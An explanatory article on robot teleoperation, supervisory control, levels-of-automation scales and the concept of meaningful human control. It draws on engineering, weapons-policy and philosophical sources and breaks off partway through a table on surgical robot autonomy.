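# Meaningful human control of robots: teleoperation, supervisory control and levels of automation

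## What are teleoperation, supervisory control and meaningful human control?

Teleoperation is the operation of a machine at a distance. The operator may sit behind a thick window or on another continent, and the machine may be a robotic arm, a vehicle, a surgical instrument or a weapon. In direct teleoperation, the person commands each movement. In supervisory control, the person sets goals, watches and occasionally intervenes, while a computer controls the movements. Shared control and traded control fall between these two. In shared control, the person and the automation act on the same movement at the same time, while in traded control they take turns.

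Meaningful human control is a standard that any of these arrangements can meet or fail to meet. People have meaningful control when they have the information, time, ability and authority to shape what a machine does, and when someone can rightly be held responsible for the result. The standard came from a campaign about weapons, long after the engineering terms had grown out of nuclear laboratories, undersea work and space programmes.

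### One robot arm, run four ways

A robot arm in a shielded room might have to lift a steel canister of radioactive waste from a rack, carry it past pipework and lower it into a transport cask. The operator sits outside the room with camera images and a hand controller.

Under direct teleoperation, the operator moves the controller and the arm copies the motion, stopping when the operator's hand stops. The operator judges the gap between the gripper and the canister from the picture, corrects, closes the gripper and steers round the pipes. The machine adds strength and reach, and perhaps some low-level steadiness. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of textbook slides on robotics, notes that even a manually flown drone may have an automatic inner loop to stabilise it.

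In shared control, the same operator uses the same controller, but software also contributes to every movement, so the arm no longer exactly follows the operator's hand. The software might hold the canister upright while the operator pushes it along, or slow the arm as it nears a pipe. In Murphy's account, the person typically supplies the deliberate part of the control and the robot supplies the reactive part.

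With traded control, the operator drives the arm up to the canister, lines up the gripper and presses a button to hand control to the computer. The computer grips and lifts the canister, carries it along a stored path, then stops above the cask and returns control. The operator lowers the canister manually.

Under supervisory control, the operator enters a goal, such as putting a canister in a cask, and some limits, such as staying below a certain speed and stopping if the grip force drops. The computer plans the movements and carries them out using its own sensors. The operator follows the job on a display and can halt or change it.

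| Pattern | Who senses | Who decides | Who acts | How often the person gives a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Person, through cameras and sometimes force feedback | Person | Arm, copying the person's hand | Continuously |
| Shared control | Person and computer together | Person sets the direction; computer corrects it | Arm, on a blend of both inputs | Continuously |
| Traded control | Whichever has the turn | Whichever has the turn | Arm, under the hand or the program | Continuously in the person's turn, then once to hand over |
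| Supervisory control | Computer; person sees a summary | Person sets goals and limits; computer picks the movements | Arm, under the program | Now and then |

Not all authors define these terms the same way. Murphy treats shared and traded control as types of supervisory control. Keeping the terms separate makes it easier to say who is controlling the machine at a given moment, though real systems often combine these types of control.

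Brooks and Sheridan did this in an early experimental system, described in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. They connected a modified laboratory arm to a computer and gave it jobs such as fetching a tool, opening a valve and taking a nut off a bolt. For the nut, the operator steered the gripper into place by hand and signalled to the computer. The computer then turned the nut half a revolution, pulled back to test whether it was free and, if it was not, turned back and tried again. At the level of movements, the operator and the computer traded control. Brooks and Sheridan called the whole scheme supervisory because the person communicated with the computer only intermittently, while the computer controlled the arm continuously.

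They compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control: switches, a joystick, and a hand-held replica of the arm with and without force feedback. Supervisory control did better than all of them except the replica with force feedback, which was slightly faster but led to more errors. Conditions were good for manual control, with no transmission delay or degraded sensors. Only three people did four of the tasks, and one person did the other two, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

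### The control loop, and where the person stands

All four patterns depend on a control loop, in which a person or machine measures the state of the world, compares it with the desired state, acts to reduce the difference, and measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature. In the waste cell, the difference might be that the gripper is four centimetres to the left of the canister. In direct teleoperation the person closes the loop by eye and hand, while in supervisory control a computer closes it.

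*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as a gripper) and the task environment. In the looser sense, a computer expands an operator's command into detailed actions without checking the results as it goes. Engineers call that open-loop operation. Because supervisors see and act through the computer in either case, they may not know which kind they are using. The difference matters a good deal if the canister slips, because a closed-loop arm can register the lost weight and stop, while an open-loop arm will carry an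 empty gripper to the cask and complete the delivery.

A person supervises the machine's fast loop through a slower one, comparing what is happening with what should happen. Three common phrases describe the person's place in that slower loop. A person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot take the next important step without a human action. A person is "on the loop" when they watch a machine that will go ahead unless someone stops it. People are "out of the loop" when the machine runs with nobody able to step in.

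A lift attendant who presses a button to reopen the closing doors for a late passenger is on the loop. Sheridan and Hennessy used this as an example of about the simplest kind of supervisory control. Some weapons are a more serious example. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. People decide the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off, but they don't press a button for each target.

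Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe people who lose awareness and skill because they watch automation instead of doing the task. Someone who is formally on the loop can therefore be out of the loop in this sense.

### The supervisor's five jobs

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five jobs: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The 1984 workshop report defines each job, but uses "instruct" instead of "teach".

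1. **Plan.** Decide what the computer should do automatically and when to shut it down. In the waste cell, this means choosing the order of the canisters, the route and the conditions for stopping.
2. **Teach.** Put the plan into the computer as a program or a set of commands.
3. **Monitor.** Watch the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments to its settings, for instance a lower speed near the pipes.
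4. **Intervene.** Break into the automatic loop to end one task and begin another, to deal with an emergency by hand, or to carry out maintenance or repairs.
5. **Learn.** Take from the experience whatever will improve the next plan.

The jobs repeat on different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting form the shortest cycle. A longer one begins when the supervisor intervenes and goes back to teach the computer something new. The cycle from learning to planning is the longest. A supervisor may spend an hour monitoring and adjusting, then have only seconds to intervene.

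Supervisory control is a different kind of work from steering. Sheridan and Hennessy described it as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". They also accepted that no supervisor can be aware of everything in a complex, partly autonomous system, or weigh every relevant factor even with all the information available. A competent supervisor therefore depends on the system to provide only the information a decision needs, to signal when something fails, and to give some indication of what the options would lead to. Much of the supervisor's control thus depends on the designer's earlier choices.

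### From hot cells to the sea floor

Crude teleoperators for earth-moving and construction existed before 1945. Modern teleoperators date from about 1945, when Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built leader-follower manipulators (called "master-slave" in the older literature) for nuclear work. The operator held one arm outside the shielded room, and a mechanical linkage made a second arm inside repeat the movement. In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, Goertz reasoned that a general-purpose manipulator needs at least seven basic movements, because an object in space has six independent motions, three of position and three of angle, and the arm must also grip the object.

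Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the cables and metal tapes, and closed-circuit television replaced the window. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* that the operator could now be any distance away. Navies fitted manipulators to submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers, especially as the work went deeper.

By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that people have trouble steering an arm or a vehicle when distance delays the picture they see, and the same problem then arose on a real mission, with the American lunar craft Surveyor. Operators facing this delay tend to make a small move, wait to see its effect, and move again. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed avoiding the problem through supervisory control, in which the operator sends a goal and a computer at the remote end closes the control loop. They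 thought this would also be useful without a delay, since a local computer can react to a slipping object or an imminent collision faster than a distant person can. Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* at an international conference on artificial intelligence.

According to Sheridan, American support for teleoperation in space then stopped for most of the 1970s, after a NASA nuclear rocket project that had paid for much of the work was cancelled. Undersea research continued and produced *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), the source of a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still debate. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the whole development into six stages, with more coming between the person and the task at each stage. In the first, a person's hands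 are directly on the task, and in the last, one person supervises several distant machines, each with its own computer.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

For most of this history, engineers asked whether a division of labour between person and machine worked. The debate on autonomous weapons made it a public question whether the person was really in control.

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 and used it in *Killer Robots* (2013) to criticise a gap in British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports targets to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would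 be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war. Article 36 replied that a human will always set some parameters of a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough.

The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed an object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

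A year later, Article 36 (2014) observed that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not by itself ensure meaningful control. In its well-known example, a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon cannot fire without that press, so the person is fully in the loop but has no meaningful control.

Horowitz and Scharre, who then worked at a Washington think tank and were more sceptical of the campaigners' demands, agreed about the button. They argued that it lacks an informed decision, and compared it with a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies on sensors and computers to know where the target is, and a computer guides the missile. In their view, the pilot is still in control because he or she uses the sensor data, along with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, to judge whether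 the shot is lawful and appropriate. They added that the makers must design and test the weapon, and the military must train its operators, so that control is effective.

How often a person gives commands is a poor guide to how much control they have. In the waste cell, an operator who clicks "approve" at each grasp the software proposes, with no picture and no idea what the canister holds, is in the loop but in much the same position as the person with the button. A supervisor who gives one command an hour may have far more control, provided they understand the job, can see it going wrong and have time to stop it.

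The phrase "meaningful human control" remained loose, partly by design. Article 36 (2016) explained that "meaningful" marks a threshold which states still had to define, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open. It also included the potential for timely intervention, which was missing from the 2013 list and which a system may need if it operates on its own for long. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so some took the phrase to mean control over whole weapon systems and others control over particular functions. Philosophers have since offered a more exact account, which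 requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people (the tracking condition) and that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition).

For robots in general, two questions follow. Which of the four patterns give people meaningful control, and under what conditions? How can a designer secure that control, so that the person who is supposed to step in is able to do so?

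## How do levels of automation sort robots, and what do the scales leave out?

A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes which parts of a task the machine does and which the person does. Most such scales are based on the ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators. Later authors changed what the scale measures, so two engineers can agree on everything a robot does and still give it different numbers.

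### Ten levels for one decision

The 1978 report dealt with unmanned submersibles that search for objects on the sea floor, recover them and work on them with an arm. Each level of its scale describes how much of a single decision, what to do next, the computer takes over.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully decided | Chooses |
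| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Lists the options and recommends one | Chooses |
| 4 | Picks an action, which the person may do or ignore | Chooses |
| 5 | Picks an action and does it if the person agrees | Approves |
| 6 | Picks an action, announces it and goes ahead unless stopped | Vetoes |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then always reports | Gets a report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Gets a report on request |
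| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | May get a report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | May get a report |

Up to level 4, the person chooses, with increasing help from the computer. At level 5 the computer chooses but acts only if the person agrees. At level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. If an operator looks away for a minute, a robot arm will not have moved at level 5 but may have finished the job at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person has no chance to prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns about it.

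A person is in the loop at level 5, where the computer needs approval to act, and on the loop at level 6, where it acts unless the person vetoes. The operator with the fire button in Article 36's example works at level 5, so you can't tell from the level alone whether anyone has thought about the approval. Level 6 doesn't set how long the person has to step in. In the 1978 wording, the computer announces its choice in plenty of time for the person to stop it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised this to a restricted time to veto, which could be ten minutes or half a second.

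The revision also changed level 1, the bottom of the scale. In the list by Parasuraman and colleagues, the human works at this level with no help from the computer, whereas in the 1978 version the computer could carry out the job. Anyone quoting a level number should therefore name the version.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A robot also has to gather and interpret information before anyone can make a decision, and the ten levels barely cover that work. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages, and the arm in the waste cell goes through all four each time it picks up a canister.

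1. **Acquiring information.** Cameras and sensors collect data. With more automation, software points the cameras and highlights what matters.
2. **Analysing it.** Someone or something turns the data into an assessment, such as the gap between gripper and canister or a warning that the arm will hit a pipe.
3. **Selecting an action.** The ten levels belong mostly here.
4. **Carrying it out.** The hand controller or the program moves the arm.

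Each stage can have its own level, from low to high, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. For example, software might measure the gap perfectly but leave the operator to choose and perform the grip. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Under the model, designers judge a design mainly by its effect on the people using it, including their workload and situation awareness, and secondarily by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

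Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had already split the work slightly differently, into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it), and assigned each to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
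| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision-making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision-making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
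| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A higher level in the table can return a function to the person. At level 6, the person and the computer generate options and choose among them together. At level 7, the computer generates all the options and the person alone chooses. Whether the person has less control at level 7 depends on the job, but the table ranks it that way for every job. The table also includes only ten of the 81 possible ways to assign the four functions to the person, the computer or both.

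### Scales made for robots and cars

Surgical robots and weapons have their own scales. For robots in general, Beer, Fisk and Rogers proposed ten levels in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), based on who senses, who plans and who acts. The scale starts with manual work and teleoperation. In assisted teleoperation, the robot steers away from an obstacle if the operator drives too close. In batch processing, the person plans and the robot carries out the plan. In decision support, both contribute plans, but the person picks one.

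The next two levels differ in who notices trouble. Under "shared control with human initiative", the robot does the whole task and the person steps in if they see a problem. Under "shared control with robot initiative", the robot asks for help. The remaining levels are executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy. Beer, Fisk and Rogers use "shared control" much more broadly than engineers who reserve it for a person and a machine acting on the same movement.

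Carmakers and regulators mostly use six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in learning robots, summarises them by who does the driving and who provides the fallback, which means dealing with situations that the system cannot handle. At L0 (no driving automation), the driver does all the driving. The system either steers or controls speed at L1 (driver assistance) and does both at L2 (partial automation), but the driver still watches the road. At L3 (conditional automation), the system also watches the road, and the driver has to take over on request. An L4 system (high automation) brings the vehicle to a safe state without relying on a driver. L5 (full automation) extends this to all roads and conditions that a human driver could manage.

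Below L5, each level applies only within an operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the system for, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and mapped area. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace in daylight and a driverless taxi that covers a city at night can both be L4, so the number means little without the domain. The level also describes the driving feature in use, not the car as a whole. A car may run at L2 on a motorway and at L0 in a village.

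The driving levels describe roles. At L3, the driver is responsible for taking over, but the label doesn't show that a driver who has been reading for twenty minutes can do so.

### One inspection robot on five scales

A wheeled robot might patrol a pumping station at night. A technician in a control room picks one of several stored routes. The robot drives itself, steers around obstacles and records each detour in a log that the technician can open. It photographs every pump with a thermal camera, flags any that is hotter than usual and proposes testing it with a vibration probe. The technician can approve that test or substitute another, and the robot then performs it. If something blocks the passage, the robot stops and signals for help.

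| Scale | Where the robot lands | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of 1978 | Level 2 for the route, 5 for the probe, 8 for detours | How much of each decision the person keeps |
| Four stages of 2000 | High for acquiring, analysing and carrying out; middling for selecting a test | A separate level for each stage |
| Function table of 1999 | Level 6, blended decision-making, for the probe | Technician and software both propose and select tests |
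| Robot levels of 2014 | Shared control with robot initiative, seventh of ten, for the patrol | The robot asks when it is stuck |
| SAE driving levels | L4 by analogy for the driving; no level for the inspection | The robot stops safely without waiting for the technician |

The first and last rows differ most. On the driving scale the robot is one step from the top, yet the probe never touches a pump without the technician's agreement. The driving levels don't count that decision because they cover how a vehicle moves, not what it does on arrival. A buyer who hears "level 4" might therefore wrongly conclude that the technician hardly matters.

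The L4 grade also depends on the robot being able to stop safely, as a wheeled machine on a level floor usually can. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against applying the driving analogy to robots in general, because a robot that is balancing or holding a load can cause harm by stopping. If the wheeled robot were holding a heavy valve in its gripper, it would need a different safe fallback, and possibly a different level.

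### Which of two robots is more automated?

Engineers who compare designs often need only a ranking. Human-factors researchers rank systems by degree of automation, which combines the level with the stage. Other things being equal, a system counts as more automated if it has a higher level of automation, automates a later stage, or both. Automating additional stages also counts as more automation.

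A robot's profile can be written as its level of automation at each stage (acquire, analyse, select, carry out), with 0 for manual, 1 for low and 2 for high. A robot with the profile (2, 2, 0, 0) is more automated than one with (2, 1, 0, 0), because it does more of the analysis and as much of everything else. By the rule about stages, (0, 0, 2, 0) also counts as more automated than (0, 2, 0, 0), because it automates selection rather than analysis.

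The rule cannot rank (0, 2, 0, 0) against (0, 0, 1, 0). The first robot diagnoses a pump fault entirely by itself and leaves the rest to the technician. The second offers no diagnosis but makes a weak contribution to the choice of action, perhaps a shortlist of tests. The shortlist comes at a later stage, which counts as more automation, but at a lower level, which counts as less. To rank the two robots, an engineer would need to know how many levels of analysis are equivalent to moving one stage later. The numbers only put levels in order. Level 2 is more than level 1, but by no known amount, so adding up each profile would be meaningless. Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that some pairs cannot be ranked, even as equals.

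Degree of automation is useful for studying whether people do worse as machines take over more of the work, but it is a poor basis for a contract or law that has to cover every design on the market.

### The case against levels

Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The bluntest criticism came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". The task force also complained that the armed services were using too little autonomy.

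The task force's main complaint was that levels direct attention to the computer, when designers need to think about how the computer and operator work together. It added that levels wrongly suggest that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that a class of vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. No single level fits a flight in which a drone takes off, follows waypoints and returns to base by itself if it loses its radio link, while a person searches for objects through its camera.

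The Defense Science Board recommended replacing levels with a framework in which designers state explicitly which cognitive functions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the computer. The division can change with the phase of the mission and the tier of command, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander. Designers must also state the trade-offs they make across the whole system.

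These objections are very strong against rating a whole robot with one number. They are weaker against the four stages, because an engineer who fills in a separate profile for each function and each phase of a mission has already done much of what the task force wanted. The complaint about collaboration is harder to answer. Endsley and Kaber's table assigns monitoring to "both" person and machine at eight of the ten levels, but it does not show who watches what or how one would alert the other. Interdependence analysis, a design method that starts from what person and machine need from each other, is a response to this gap.

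A single line from manual to automatic also wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control. When software keeps the canister upright, for example, the operator of the arm in the waste cell can place it more accurately.

Researchers have also disputed whether levels predict performance. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal special issue that opened with an article by David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 table, re-examining the assumptions behind such frameworks. Replying to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people ran complex industrial processes with the help of automation. They reported that human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance there, citing their own analysis, which was still in preparation. They wanted research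 to start from the problems of people who design real control rooms. Their evidence concerns process plants and may not carry over to a single robot arm, but it is a reason not to assume that a robot's level of automation predicts performance.

Defenders reply that designers have to divide the work somehow, and that levels show the possible ways to do so. Experimenters need levels too, because they must be able to describe a change in automation to learn what it does. Endsley and Kaber tested their levels on thirty people in a simulated control task. They could therefore report, for example, that performance was worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, a result that a one-line scale would have hidden.

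Levels can also record a choice about how much autonomy to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which deals mainly with software, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from what the agent is able to do. Similarly, the inspection robot's owner may require approval for every probe test even after the robot has become good at choosing tests. This defence of levels works when they are assigned function by function, but it does little to justify a single grade for the whole robot on a brochure.

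### Levels for robots that learn

Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a program trained on demonstrations or by trial and error to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Often the policy is a single neural network with no clear boundaries between the four stages. A designer can still add an approval step before the robot moves, but can't easily keep the network's analysis while turning off its choice of action.

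Several proposals of 2025 graded such robots mainly by ability. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) adapted the five levels used for driving to the range of tasks a robot can do, from one well-defined task to almost anything a person might want. The scale in *A Survey* (2025) runs from IR-L0 to IR-L4 and covers social understanding as well as autonomy. A Chinese standard for humanoid robots, which the China Institute of Electronics released in May 2025, has five levels across four dimensions: perception, decision-making, execution and collaboration. It includes 22 primary indicators, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). A robot could get a high grade on any of these scales even if a person approved its every move. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), which proposes five levels for robots in healthcare, notes that one system may be at different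 levels for perception and for interaction, and advises against pursuing higher levels indiscriminately.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) puts the person back into the definition. Its ladder pairs each level of ability with a human role:

- **L0:** the person controls every movement.
- **L1:** the person breaks the task into steps and orders each one, such as a single grasp.
- **L2:** the robot completes one predefined task while a person watches, ready to take over.
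- **L3:** the robot follows spoken or written instructions through several steps, and the person must respond to a request for help within a set time.
- **L4:** the person assigns missions and deals with exceptions afterwards, from a distance.
- **L5:** the person states goals and preferences, and needs no technical skill.

The survey puts today's general-purpose learned policies at L3 and found no published evidence of sustained, unattended L4 operation across a broad, validated domain. Pairing the robot's ability with the human's role makes the levels easy to read, but the two can point to different levels. The inspection robot does one predefined job and doesn't understand language, which suggests L2. Its technician sits in another room and handles problems as they come in, which is closer to L4. A simple robot in a well-mapped building may need less supervision than a more capable one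 in a kitchen.

In *We know how to build smarter robots* (2026), Atharv Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, leaves out the operator's attention and instead sorts robots by how they process information and produce behaviour. Level 0 is teleoperation and level 1 is imitation of recorded demonstrations. At level 2, the robot detects its own uncertainty, pauses and learns from a person's correction. At level 3, it labels its own successes and failures. Level 4 is reinforcement learning, which Kolhar equates with full autonomy. The scale helps testers because a robot that keeps rewriting its own policy needs different tests from one that replays a demonstration. But it is a misleading guide to control, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning can still run under constant supervision, with a person's hand on the stop button.

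*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* grades the evidence for trusting a robot from T0, with no substantiated claim, to T5, where the operator keeps the claim valid as tasks and software change. Each grade applies to a particular system, task, environment and arrangement of authority, so one robot can hold several. The weakest safety-critical dimension limits the grade, which can fall when the evidence expires. A very general robot with poor monitoring may stay at T1, while a narrow industrial machine may reach T4. This scale comes closer than other recent proposals to what a supervisor needs to know, but the paper leaves the numerical thresholds to standards for each field.

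Researchers still use much coarser labels. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that combine robots with language models, sorts the robots into teleoperated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Its teleoperated group includes robots whose language model translates an operator's general command into detailed actions. This arrangement is closer to supervisory control by the older engineering definitions.

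With learned policies, control can also pass between robot and person within seconds. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a training method in which the robot calls for a person when a situation looks unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail. Its designers set the thresholds for these calls according to how many interventions they will allow, so the division of work depends partly on how much human time they are willing to use.

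*Physical AI* (2026) describes an episode in which a robot misses, an operator corrects it by teleoperation and the robot carries on alone. The episode as a whole is not autonomous just because it ends in success, and the survey recommends recording the operator's actions separately from the robot's. Counting takeovers is also not enough, because having fewer of them is no improvement if failures rise. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* says that anyone who claims greater autonomy should specify which decisions the machine now makes reliably and where human supervision has moved. For the inspection robot, the claim might be that it chooses its own way round obstacles, and that the technician who used to steer it now handles blocked passages and approves each probe test.

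## Which patterns of control count as meaningful human control?

Direct teleoperation comes closest to guaranteeing meaningful human control, because the machine moves only when a person moves it. Shared, traded and supervisory control can meet the standard too, but only under additional conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, developed an influential version of these conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argued that a system must satisfy both a tracking condition and a tracing condition.

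Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of personal responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may know that they ought to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to. They are excused because the phobia keeps them from acting on that reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is not excused, because they chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a robot as part of the process by which a person acts, so both conditions apply to the person and the robot together.

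### Tracking: responding to the right reasons

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, however much software is between those people and the result. "Reasons" here includes goals, plans, rules and values. The system must also respond to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, a robot can't act on its owner's wish to protect bystanders if it doesn't detect them.

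A good record is not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked what someone would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a robot has a detector for people in its path. The detector tracks their presence only if two statements hold across a wide range of circumstances:

- If a person were in the path, the detector would report one.
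- If nobody were in the path, the detector would not report one.

The inspection robot in the pumping station passes, for this one purpose, if it stops for anybody in the passage, in light or darkness, standing or lying down. It fails if it has learned to stop for high-visibility jackets because everyone wore one during its training. The staff might not find out for months, since they wear the jackets too. A real image classifier made the same kind of mistake when it learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

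Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a case from the Falklands war to show how control can fail in use. By their account, a British naval defence system classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type, although Argentina had fired this one. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the system responded only to a missile's type.

The purpose determines how reliable the response has to be, and designers can make the response more reliable by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still meet the condition on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane. A locked gate could likewise help the inspection robot meet it.

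Tracking doesn't guarantee that a system does good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands the weapon and is plainly to blame. In their view, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the attack is a crime.

### Tracing: someone who understands and answers for it

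The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver who was too drunk to steer is still responsible for having chosen to drink.

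The inspection robot meets the condition if its technician knows, for example, that polished metal can cause false readings from the thermal camera, and also knows that the station will hold the technician responsible for an overheated pump that nobody checked. It fails the condition if one person has the knowledge and another accepts the responsibility. The robot's developers might know about polished metal but regard missed pumps as the station's problem, while the technician accepts responsibility for the pumps but believes that the camera detects every overheated one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and its commanders. In such cases, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result, even though everyone involved may be competent and well-meaning.

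Tracing mainly helps prevent accidents, though it also helps assign blame after them. A person who understands a system's limits and expects to answer for them has both the means and the motive to prevent harm. Airline pilots, for instance, rely on collision-avoidance equipment that they can override. They should check beforehand that it will let them do their duty, or have someone check it for them. If the designers have made that check impossible, responsibility moves back to them.

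### Four properties that a designer can look for

Engineers can't measure "relevant reasons" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the two conditions into four properties. It illustrates them with a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The system needs a morally bounded operating domain. An ordinary operational design domain describes where a system can work, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added where it ought to work. The arm in the waste cell may be able to move canisters while a maintenance worker is inside, but a moral boundary would rule this out. Such boundaries are often blurred because the people affected want different things. A car's passengers may care about speed, for example, while people nearby care about safety. Cavalcante Siebert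 and colleagues therefore leave it to people to decide when a system should depart from its boundaries, or whether to use it at all.

The person and the machine also need compatible representations, meaning that their models of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what must fit together. Traded control is especially vulnerable to a mismatch. For example, a car is left with nobody driving it if the driver thinks the car is in control while its software has assigned control to the driver.

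The property about ability and authority does the most to separate real control from nominal control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took it from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, and it amounts to a simple ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and they should be given that authority only where they are able to use it. A driver may have full authority to brake but lacks the ability if the car warns them only in the last second. A manager who approves the software's ranking of applicants without assessing anyone has the final say but very little control. In Article 36's fire button example, the operator likewise has authority without the ability to exercise control.

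Lastly, there must be explicit links between the machine's actions and people's decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to start from any outcome and find the decisions behind it, which requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the tracing condition did in 2018. If the inspection robot's technician understands it perfectly but nobody logged who raised the temperature threshold for alarms, the robot could meet the 2018 tracing condition without meeting this one.

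A design team can use the four properties as a list of things to examine and debate, but none of them has a set threshold. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether the same robot is under meaningful human control.

### What a surgeon has to do at each level

Research on surgical robots matches patterns of control to the duties they create in unusual detail. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots and required the doctor to stay in control "to a significant extent" at every level short of full autonomy. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, asked what that requirement means in practice for levels 0 to 3.

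| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hands, scaling movements down and filtering out tremor | Operate | Da Vinci in standard use |
| 1. Assistance | Constrains or corrects the surgeon's movements | Notice a wrong correction and override it | RIO, for cutting bone |
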